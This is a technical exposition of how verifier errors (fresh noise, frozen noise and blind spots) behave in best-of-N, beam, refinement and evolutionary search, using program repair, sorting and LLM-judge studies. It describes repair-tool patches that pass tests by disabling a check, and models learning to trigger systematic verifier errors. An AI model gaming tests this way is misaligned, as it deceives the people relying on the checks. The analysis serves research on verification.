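# Random verifier errors and systematic verifier blind spots in sequential search

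## What is a verifier's random error, and what is a blind spot?

In verifier-guided search, one process proposes possible solutions to a problem and another decides which to keep. The first process is called the generator, and it might be a language model or a program that makes random changes to an existing design. Each proposal is a candidate, which may be a complete solution or only the first few steps of one. The second process, the verifier, accepts, rejects or scores candidates. It stands in for the true standard, which is usually too slow or too expensive to apply thousands of times, and which sometimes nobody can write down. Verifiers therefore make mistakes, and in a search that runs for many rounds, a candidate kept by mistake in one round can become the starting point for the next.

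### An example from program repair

In automatic program repair, the generator is typically a language model, and each candidate is a patch, a change to the code that should fix a reported bug. The verifier is a suite of unit tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The true standard is correct behaviour on every input, but the tests cover only some inputs.

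Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three repair tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects. In one task, from the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, creating a two-dimensional point with automatic evaluation switched off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even when both coordinates were ordinary integers. With evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned something that Python treats as true whatever the input, so the check for imaginary coordinates always raised the error. The developers changed the check to raise the error only when the imaginary part is definitely nonzero. The patch from the repair tool CodeStory instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This stops the crash and passes the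 tests, but it also lets users create points with imaginary coordinates, which the check was meant to prevent.

The tests' verdict on that patch was a false acceptance, often called a false positive, because the verifier accepted a wrong candidate. In a false rejection, or false negative, the verifier rejects a correct candidate, as when an answer checker expects "1/2" and rejects "0.5". Verifiers differ in which error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances on a set of mathematics problems, while a language model verifier produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on the same set.

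The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 11.0% for the patches that passed their tests, partly by extrapolating from 77 patches they inspected by hand. Suppose a search draws 1,300 patches, 300 correct and 1,000 wrong, and the tests accept all 300 correct patches and 100 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is 10%, but 25% of the 400 accepted patches are wrong. The share of accepted patches that are correct, here 75%, is the precision ceiling, which limits the success rate however many candidates the search draws. If the search can use only the tests to choose a patch, it has a 75% chance of ending with a correct one, and drawing 13,000 patches from the same generator would not change that chance.

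### How different searches use a verifier

In best-of-N sampling, the simplest procedure, the generator draws N complete candidates independently, the verifier scores them, and the search returns the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N is not sequential, because the scores are used only at the end and no candidate is built from another.

Step-level beam search applies the verifier to partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version in which a language model works through a mathematics problem one step at a time. At each step, the verifier ranks K partial solutions and the search keeps the top b. The language model then writes K/b continuations of each, bringing the total back to K. With K = 64 and b = 8, one of the settings the paper analyses, each step permanently discards 56 partial solutions.

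Tree search with backtracking keeps the branches that beam search discards. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known form, extends a promising branch, updates its scores based on what it finds, and can return to a branch it left earlier. Yu and colleagues note that backtracking makes search more effective but less efficient.

In iterative refinement, the generator receives its previous candidate and the verifier's report, then writes a revised version. Anything the verifier did not flag tends to stay unchanged in the next version. Wang and colleagues used a small loop of this kind to write tests for comparing patches. When a generated test failed under both of the patches it was meant to distinguish, they sent the test and its results back to the language model for repair, for two cycles.

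Evolutionary search keeps one or more candidates, makes altered copies of them, and selects which survive by score. *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2022) describes a minimal version, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which holds a single string of n bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the new string if its score is at least as high. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) analyses a related but much larger method from drug discovery. A generative model proposes M molecules, a scoring procedure rates them, the best N of the old and new molecules stay in the pool, and the model is retrained on that pool before the next round.

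Beam search, tree search, refinement and evolutionary search are all sequential because each round builds its candidates from those that scored well with the verifier in earlier rounds. Tree search differs slightly because it can also return to a branch that once scored badly.

### Three kinds of error with the same average

A verifier need not give the same verdict every time. Its acceptance propensity for a candidate x, written θ(x), is the probability that one run of the verifier accepts x. A perfect verifier has θ(x) = 1 for every correct candidate and θ(x) = 0 for every wrong one. The false acceptance rate is the average of θ(x) over the wrong candidates, and the false rejection rate is the average of 1 − θ(x) over the correct ones. Both averages depend on which candidates the generator happens to produce, so the same tests can have one error rate with one language model and a different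 rate with another. (Where a verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, "accepts" means that the score clears the bar for survival.)

An average of 10% can arise in very different ways. Suppose first that the only test that can expose the fault in the 1,000 wrong patches depends on the timing of two threads. In one run out of ten, the fault doesn't show and the test passes, so every wrong patch has θ(x) = 0.1. This is fresh noise, which is random error that the verifier draws again on each run, even for the same candidate.

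Now suppose the repair system saves time by storing each patch's first verdict and never running the tests on that patch again. About 100 wrong patches pass by luck and keep that pass permanently. If we treat the tests and the store together as the verifier, θ(x) is 1 for those 100 patches and 0 for the other 900. The error has become frozen noise, which is drawn once per candidate, stays the same on every later run, and is unrelated between candidates. Fackeldey and Schütte point out this effect of storing scores. The search procedure itself can therefore freeze the noise, and *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) treats this as a design choice between scoring a solution once and reusing the score, or scoring it again at every use. A language model that judges deterministically may also have frozen noise if its verdict depends on accidents of wording.

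In the last version the tests are perfectly repeatable, but none of them covers imaginary coordinates with evaluation switched off. Of the 1,000 wrong patches, 100 suppress the check as CodeStory's patch did, and these pass every time. The other 900 have faults that the tests catch, so they fail every time. The 100 patches that pass form a blind spot, which is a set of related wrong candidates that the verifier reliably accepts because they share a property it misjudges.

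| Kind of error | θ(x) over 1,000 wrong patches | The same accepted patch, checked again | A small edit of an accepted patch, still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 0.1 for every patch | passes one time in ten | passes one time in ten |
| Frozen noise | 1 for 100 scattered patches, 0 for 900 | always passes | passes one time in ten |
| Blind spot | 1 for the 100 patches that silence the check, 0 for 900 | always passes | always passes, if the edit leaves the check silent |

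The average of θ(x) is 0.1 in each row, so a published false acceptance rate would be the same for all of them. The variance of θ(x) over the wrong patches is 0 under fresh noise and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under both frozen noise and the blind spot. Distinguishing the latter two requires comparing pairs, each consisting of a wrong patch and a small edit of it that is also wrong. The covariance of their propensities is 0 under frozen noise and reaches 0.09 in a blind spot, provided that small edits never carry a patch into or out of the blind spot. A blind spot is therefore defined by both the verifier and a notion of which candidates are related. In a search, two candidates are related if the generator makes one from the other.

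Blind spots of this sort have long been documented in program repair. Early systems often generated patches with a method such as genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search, and then filtered them with the test suite. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) calls this approach generate-and-validate. Qi and colleagues studied the output of three repair systems in 2015, and *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that 92% to 98% of those systems' patches passed the tests without being a good general fix. Most of these failures were alike in that the patches avoided the bug by deleting functionality, as *Astor* (2018) reports for the systems GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Answer checkers in mathematics also have blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which one checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000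 or larger.

### Where the line between random and systematic falls

Most writing on verifier errors divides them into random and systematic, and frozen noise does not clearly belong to either category. As the table shows, frozen noise repeats when the verifier checks the same patch again, as a blind spot does, but like fresh noise it does not carry over to an edited version of the patch.

Optimisation theory pays most attention to whether an oracle gives a fresh answer when asked the same question again. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) observes that if it does, asking each question a number of times logarithmic in the problem's size usually suffices to eliminate the noise, but if the oracle always repeats its answer, much less of the noise can be averaged out. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) models the second case: each comparison is wrong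 independently with some probability below one half, and asking again yields the same response. The term "frozen" also comes from this literature. Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024), in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, use it for noise that stays the same when a point is evaluated again.

Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model by rewarding the responses that an automatic verifier accepts, distinguishes random from systematic errors differently. It now uses the definition in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is random if, given the true verdict, it is independent of the query and the response. It is systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword or closeness to the right number. Gupta and Joshi adopt this definition in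 their survey and add the practical consequence that a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

This definition identifies blind spots well, but it doesn't settle whether frozen noise is random or systematic. Once drawn, a frozen error is a fixed function of the response, like a systematic error, but it doesn't depend on any property that another response could share. The ambiguity matters little in training as long as the model seldom writes the same response twice, because the same error then seldom recurs. Friedrich and colleagues use this fact in a proof about the compact genetic algorithm, which stores probabilities for each bit instead of a best candidate. The algorithm almost never draws the same string twice, so a theorem about redrawn noise also applies to it under frozen noise. The theorem's reasoning doesn't carry over to a search that keeps a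 favoured candidate for many rounds, because the search compares every new candidate with the same score, including any error that inflated it.

A verifier can also combine the two. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers that accept wrong responses containing a trigger word only 80% or 50% of the time, which amounts to a blind spot with fresh random error added.

### The central claim

The claim about sequential search is that later checks remove random errors, while blind spots, the errors that similar candidates share, survive every check and steer the search toward candidates that the verifier reliably misjudges. When a wrong candidate passes by luck, later checks on it, or on candidates built from it, expose the mistake because the luck does not carry over from one check to the next. Only blind spots steer the search, because their errors are inherited, meaning that a mistake about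 one candidate also applies to the candidates built from it. If a refinement loop starts from CodeStory's patch, tidies the code and repairs some other failure, each new version still silences the check and passes, so patches of this type gain an advantage over any genuine attempt at a fix that fails a test.

A blind spot can steer the generator only if the generator can reach it. Gupta and Joshi find that systematic errors affect training much as noise does when the model cannot learn to trigger them. The direction of the error also matters, since in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, while systematic false acceptances could stall or wreck it.

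It is less certain that the search will remove random errors. It can do so without running the verifier twice on the same candidate, and rerunning the verifier can even hurt. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple evolutionary algorithms withstand a constant fraction of faulty scores if they never rescore a parent, because the search can find a nearby candidate that truly deserves the mistaken score. But that proof covers only particular algorithms and problems. Lengler and colleagues prove that frozen noise can trap an evolutionary search that always keeps its best-scoring candidate, even when the verifier has no blind spot.

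## What do repeated checks remove, and what do they leave?

The simplest remedy for an unreliable verifier is to run it several times on the same candidate and follow the majority. This works very well against random errors that vary from run to run, but does nothing about an error that repeats every time. If a wrong candidate passes more often than it fails, a majority vote makes it more likely to be accepted.

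### Majority votes under fresh noise

Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict in 10% of its runs, on correct and wrong candidates alike, and one run's error has no bearing on the next. A majority of three runs is wrong if at least two of them are. There are three ways for exactly two runs to err, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and one way for all three to err, with probability 0.001. The total is 0.028, so three runs cut the error from 10% to 2.8%. Five runs cut it to 0.86%, because

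10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

and nine runs cut it to 0.09%.

This decline is exponential. Take an odd number of runs, k, each wrong with probability p below one half. There are 2^k possible patterns of right and wrong verdicts, and exactly half of them contain more wrong verdicts than right ones. A pattern with t wrong verdicts has probability p^t × (1 − p)^(k − t), which is less than (p(1 − p))^(k/2) whenever t is more than half of k. Adding up the 2^(k−1) patterns gives

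P(majority wrong) ≤ ½ × (2√(p(1 − p)))^k.

For p = 0.1 the bound is ½ × 0.6^k, so 27 runs bring the error below one in a million. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the verifier's accuracy approaches chance. At p = 0.4 the factor per run is 0.98 instead of 0.6, and the same guarantee takes about 640 runs.

A fixed number of runs is wasteful, since most candidates are clear after two or three. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a rule that stops once one verdict is far enough ahead. The rule starts from even odds and updates them after every run. With a 10% error rate, each run multiplies or divides the odds by 9, so a lead of three verdicts means odds of 729 to 1, or an error of 0.14%. By their formula, reaching that lead takes at most 3.75 runs on average, whereas a majority vote over a fixed seven runs still errs 0.27% of the time.

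### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

A real search makes thousands of such decisions, and a single early mistake could spoil the result. Computer scientists have worked out the effect of such mistakes on sorting, where the verifier compares two items and reports which is larger. As in sequential search, each comparison depends on the outcomes of earlier ones.

Sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons when none of them errs. If each one errs 10% of the time, the obvious solution is to repeat every comparison and take the majority. The majority's error rate must then be below one in n log₂ n. That rate falls exponentially with the number of repeats, so on the order of log n repeats are enough. A million items need about 20 million comparisons, and by the bound above, repeating each one 41 times would keep the chance of any mistake below 1%.

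Other methods need far fewer comparisons. Gu and Xu prove that for large n the best possible algorithm needs about 2.28 × n log₂ n comparisons at a 10% error rate, little more than twice as many as sorting without errors. Their algorithm tolerates some early mistakes and corrects them later. It sorts a small random sample of the items and uses the sample to divide the range into short sublists. It then assigns each remaining item to a sublist by a quick search that is allowed to fail with probability 1/log n. It compares items carefully only within the sublists, and at the end it moves the few items that went to the wrong sublist.

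*Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1994 method by Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal that uses backtracking to find the place of a new item in a sorted list. The search walks down a tree of narrowing intervals and tests at each node whether the item belongs in that interval. If the comparisons contradict each other, it steps back up and tries again. It stops only after a logarithmic number of consistent comparisons at the same leaf. A wrong turn adds a few steps, because the tests further down will probably expose it.

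Both algorithms support the claim that later checks remove random errors, and they show that a search can benefit without rechecking every decision. But the search needs some way to revisit a mistake, which a beam search lacks once it has permanently discarded the right partial solution.

### When a repeated check always gives the same answer

Now suppose that each comparison still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but repeating it always gives the same answer. Repeats are then useless, and no algorithm can be expected to find the exact order of a long list. Approximate sorting is still possible, because comparisons with other items give indirect evidence about which of two items comes first.

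If two items, x and y, are neighbours in the true order, every other item is either larger than both or smaller than both, so only the direct comparison of x with y bears on which comes first. No other comparison can reveal an error in it. If one item, z, lies between them, the comparisons of x with y, x with z, and z with y should all come out differently if x and y swap places. Their errors are independent, so the majority of the three is wrong 2.8% of the time, the same as for three runs of a verifier with fresh noise. Two items in between give five relevant comparisons and an error of 0.86%, and m items give 2m + 1 comparisons. This calculation treats the positions of the items in between as known, which a sorting algorithm cannot do, but it explains why items far apart in the true order almost never end up the wrong way round, while neighbours often do.

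In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) measure how good an approximate order is by dislocation, the distance between an item's place in the output and its true rank. For error rates below one quarter, their algorithm almost always puts each of n items within a constant multiple of log n places of its true rank, and the dislocations add up to at most a constant multiple of n. They prove that no algorithm, however long it runs, can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm takes time proportional to n log n, as ordinary sorting does.

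Under frozen noise, the search replaces repeated checks with comparisons against different elements. The 2018 version again walks down a tree of intervals and backtracks on contradictions. Each time it returns to a node, it compares the new item with the next element further out from the interval, so it never repeats a comparison at that node. The error in each new comparison is independent of the error in the previous one.

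For a verifier of patches or proofs, this means that checks on related candidates can remove frozen noise, as long as the correctness of one candidate is evidence about the correctness of another. If a wrong patch passed only because of how it happened to be worded, a judge that reads five rewordings of it will probably reject most of them. If the patch falls in a blind spot, the judge will pass all five, because its errors lack the independence that the sorting results require.

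### Errors placed by an opponent

Independent errors are the easiest case. At the opposite extreme, an opponent chooses where the errors go. Mathematicians have studied this as a version of Twenty Questions in which the player who answers may lie. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) analyzes a game in which one player thinks of one of n objects and the other must identify it with certainty from yes-or-no answers, up to a fraction r of which may be lies. If r is below a certain threshold, the questioner can always succeed with a number of questions proportional to log n, but above the threshold no number of questions is enough.

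The threshold depends on the rules:

| Rule for the player who answers | Largest tolerable share of lies |
|---|---|
| At no point may lies exceed a fraction r of the answers so far | ½ |
| Lies may not exceed a fraction r of the answers by the end | ⅓ |
| As above, but the player sees all the questions before answering | ¼ |

When the questions are fixed in advance, the threshold is ¼ because the player can make two objects indistinguishable by lying on about a quarter of the questions. Each object corresponds to a list of true answers, and among many such lists, at least two must differ on no more than about half of the questions. If the player lies on half of those, the record fits both objects equally well. A questioner who sees each answer before choosing the next question can ask more about whatever is still in doubt, which raises the threshold to ⅓.

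A search can tolerate random errors at any rate below ½, but letting an opponent choose where the errors fall can halve the rate it tolerates. The comparison isn't exact, because the liar game requires certainty and the sorting results require only a high probability of success. An opponent with few lies also does little damage. According to Geissmann and colleagues' 2025 account of earlier work, an opponent limited to k lies can be beaten with log n + k log log n questions plus a term of order k log k. The danger comes from a steady share of errors that fall where the search most needs a correct answer. A verifier is not an opponent, but its average error rate doesn't show whether its errors fall in those places.

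### What survives repeated checks

Many random errors can hide a few repeatable ones. Suppose that, out of 10,000 wrong candidates, the verifier has fresh noise on each check with θ = 0.1 for 9,990, and the other 10 lie in a blind spot with θ = 1. The false acceptance rate is 10.09%, and the 10 blind-spot candidates would be hard to detect from a single run. With repeated checks, a candidate survives only if every check accepts it.

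| Checks passed | Expected survivors with θ = 0.1 | Survivors with θ = 1 | Blind spot's share of surviving wrong candidates | Chance that a surviving wrong candidate passes the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 999 | 10 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 99% | 99% |

The first three checks eliminate 99.8% of the wrong candidates. The next two eliminate about ten more candidates, and further checks eliminate practically none. Each check multiplies a candidate's chance of remaining by θ, its propensity to pass. After k checks that chance is θ^k, so the candidates with the highest propensity come to dominate, however few there were at the start. The false acceptance rate among the survivors (last column) rises from 10% to 99%, although the verifier has not changed.

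Requiring unanimity also rejects many correct candidates. If a correct candidate passes each check with probability 0.9, only 59% of them pass all five. Requiring a majority of five keeps 99.1%, but it accepts about 86 of the 9,990 ordinary wrong candidates along with the ten from the blind spot. The choice between the two rules trades false rejections against random false acceptances, and neither rule removes the ten. The same would be true if the ten were scattered candidates with frozen errors.

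### Independent work, shared failures

The same arithmetic arose in the 1980s in work on N-version programming, which engineers proposed as a way to make very reliable software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Separate teams write N programs to one specification, and a majority vote decides each output. If the programs fail independently, a vote among a few of them should almost never be wrong. In the NASA technical memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) examined what happens if the failures are not independent.

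They let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers, in some large population, whose program would fail on input x. For a verifier, the input becomes a wrong candidate and the failure becomes an acceptance. Choose two programs at random. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives the probability of a joint failure:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that a wrong candidate would pass both checks if they were independent, and the variance is the excess over that. In the example of 10,000 candidates, a wrong candidate passes two checks with probability 0.01099, of which 0.01018 is the first term and 0.00081 is the variance. The excess is small, but it comes almost entirely from the ten candidates that no number of checks will remove.

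Eckhardt and Lee conclude, against the intuition of the time, that programmers who never communicate still produce programs whose failures are correlated, unless every input is equally likely to cause a failure. They illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same condition. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected from independent coins. The correlation comes entirely from the shared condition.

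How much this matters depends on the spread of θ. In one of their examples, no programmers fail on 98.98% of inputs, between 1% and 10% fail on each of the rest, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs then reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent it would reduce them more than a hundred thousandfold. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, where 5 would be enough under independence.

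Voting still helps in that example because θ never exceeds ½. On inputs where θ is above ½, adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to fail. As the number of voters grows, the vote's probability of failure approaches 1 on those inputs, stays at ½ where θ is exactly ½, and approaches 0 where θ is below ½. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which the failure rate falls until there are seven programs and then rises with each addition. In another case, all programs are right except on a set of inputs where 60% of programmers fail, and any majority vote does worse than a single program. A low average failure rate doesn't rule this out, because the few failures may occur on inputs where θ is above ½.

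They had no measurements of θ. Knight and Leveson (1986) supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student so that a common test set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

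Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 tests. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

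About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The shared faults were generally more obscure than the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the ordinary slips, which would leave shared misconceptions over-represented among the remaining faults. Repeated checks in the worked example likewise leave a higher proportion of repeatable errors.

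The experiment covered one small program, and most of its programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Some of its proponents attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the attacks misdescribed what they had done. The question matters again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce.

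### When more votes lower precision

Eckhardt and Lee needed to consider only failures, but a search depends on the balance between failures and the correct candidates it keeps. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out when a larger vote worsens that balance.

Let B_k(θ) be the probability that a majority of k runs, with k odd, accepts a candidate whose propensity is θ. The vote's true acceptance rate, T_k, is the average of B_k(θ) over the correct candidates, and its false acceptance rate, F_k, is the average over the wrong ones. Iyengar's Proposition 2 states that, as k grows, T_k approaches the share of correct candidates with θ above ½ plus half the share with θ exactly ½, and F_k approaches the corresponding quantity for wrong candidates. This is Eckhardt and Lee's limit applied to both groups. The proposition also states that voting changes neither rate if every θ is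 0 or 1, because every run then gives the same verdict on a given candidate.

The remaining part concerns precision. If a share c of the candidates is correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which is the precision ceiling, equals

cT_k / (cT_k + (1 − c)F_k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c) × (F_k/T_k)).

The number of votes enters only through the ratio F_k/T_k. A vote of k runs therefore lowers the ceiling, compared with a single run, exactly when

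F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

Voting lowers precision if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in false acceptances alone does not necessarily lower precision.

Voting over repeated runs can lower or raise the ceiling, as two examples from Iyengar show. In both, 40% of candidates are correct. Among the wrong ones, 60% are plausible enough to pass 75% of runs, and the rest pass 5%. A single run therefore accepts 47% of the wrong candidates, and a very large vote accepts 60%. In the first example, 90% of correct candidates always pass and the other 10% never do. Voting accepts more wrong candidates but no more correct ones, so the ceiling falls from 56.1% to 50%. In the second, every correct candidate passes 60% of runs. A large vote accepts all of them, so the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6% even though the vote also accepts more wrong candidates.

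Iyengar checked which situation real judges produce, using published verdicts from eight language model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each "call" picks one of the eight judges at random, so θ is the share of judges that accept an answer. The data therefore show how much different judges agree, but not how much a single judge varies between runs.

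| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls against one | 0.507 to 0.534 (× 1.052) | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine calls against one | 0.931 to 0.955 (× 1.026) | × 1.07 |
| Problems on which the precision ceiling moves in the stated direction | falls on 61% | rises on 86% |
| Mean ceiling per problem, one call and nine calls | 0.717 and 0.718 (order not stated) | 0.569 and 0.638 |

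On MATH-500, the pooled figures meet Iyengar's condition, since 1.052 exceeds 1.026. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, and a majority vote is nearly certain to accept such answers. In practice, however, the eight extra calls per answer did little harm and had essentially no benefit. The mean ceiling stayed at about 0.72, and the measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

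Repeated checks helped on GPQA. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, which can happen only if many wrong answers fool fewer than half of the judges. Nine calls raised the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers per question, by 3.3 points with 16, and by 4.8 points with 64. But when Iyengar fixed a budget and counted each call the same as a new answer, always making nine calls ended 3.84 points below the best allocation, while always making one ended 2.58 points below it. The extra calls used up budget that could have gone to more answers.

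With 64 candidates, a forecast from average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA, but the real gain was 4.8. Iyengar attributes the gap to the judges' accuracy, which varied with question difficulty, so a single pooled rate described few questions well. A forecast using each question's own candidates and verdicts predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Panels of different models are a common answer to the weaknesses of a single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They performed natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from ChaosNLI-MNLI, each labelled by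 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

The measure is the effective sample size, which survey statisticians use for correlated responses. If k votes have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation φ, the variance of their mean is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance of one vote. Independent votes would give 1/k. The panel is therefore worth

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

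independent votes. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, so a panel of any size with this correlation is worth fewer than three votes. Five judges already provide 1.96.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct labels. On two related datasets, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and the best judge was more accurate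 than the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Eckhardt and Lee's model attributes joint failures to inputs that are hard for everyone. Kohli tested a version of that explanation by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed. The grouping accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. The judges seem to share difficulties that people do not have. For example, wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on items that the whole panel got wrong, although only 16.5% of items had that label. These results call for some caution because Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and a judge that differs from a narrow human majority is not clearly wrong.

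The effective number of votes is also a limited guide to search. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures whose probability varies from input to input, and the example of 10,000 wrong candidates supports their doubt. When runs are independent for a given candidate, the correlation between two verdicts is Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the average of θ. For those candidates the correlation is 0.009, so five checks are equivalent to 4.8 independent votes. By that measure the verifier has almost no correlated error, yet 99% of the wrong candidates that pass all five checks come from the blind spot.

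## What does one round of selection do to each kind of error?

A search with spare compute can rerun the verifier on existing candidates or draw new ones. Rerunning the verifier can remove random errors that vary between checks. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but does not change the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong. Best-of-N sampling selects only once, so it shows this difference without the complications of later rounds.

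### Drawing more and checking more

Suppose the generator draws N candidates for one task, the verifier accepts or rejects each of them, and the search submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Two quantities determine the result:

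a = τp, the probability that a single draw is correct and the verifier accepts it;

s = τp + f(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts a single draw, correct or not.

The verifier rejects all N draws with probability (1 − s)^N, and then the search has nothing to submit. Otherwise it submits an accepted candidate, which is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two factors gives a formula that Iyengar proves, on the assumption that candidates for the same task are independent:

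S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

N appears only in the second factor, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the precision ceiling.

Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then a = 0.18, s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and the ceiling is 69%. If the search requires two acceptances and the errors are independent on each check, a correct candidate passes both with probability 0.81 and a wrong one with probability 0.01, so the ceiling rises to 0.162/0.170, or 95%. If the errors are fixed properties of the candidates, the second check accepts every candidate the first one did, and the ceiling stays at 69%.

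| Candidates drawn | One check | Two checks, fresh errors | Two checks, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 16.2% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 57.8% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 93.0% | 69.1% |
| No limit | 69.2% | 95.3% | 69.2% |

With a single candidate, the second check does slight harm, because it can only block the submission. Iyengar found a larger loss among software agents. When an agent had one attempt at each issue, filtering its patches through a language model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

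Real verifiers usually make both kinds of error. Suppose that 1% of wrong candidates always pass and the other 99% pass 9.1% of the time, which keeps f at 10%. The ceiling is then 91.8% after two checks and 94.4% after three, but it falls to 94.2% after four and 90% after ten. Each check removes a tenth of the remaining correct candidates but none of the wrong ones in the blind spot, so more checking eventually makes the accepted set worse.

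The gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it can be wide. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produces at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of 128 competition mathematics problems, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% right. Iyengar also proves that success is at most N × f below that of a verifier with no false acceptances, so small trials can easily miss such a gap. If f is 0.1%, the difference is at most one percentage point up to N = 10, and a team that tests its verifier at that scale could mistake it for a perfect one.

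### Picking the highest score

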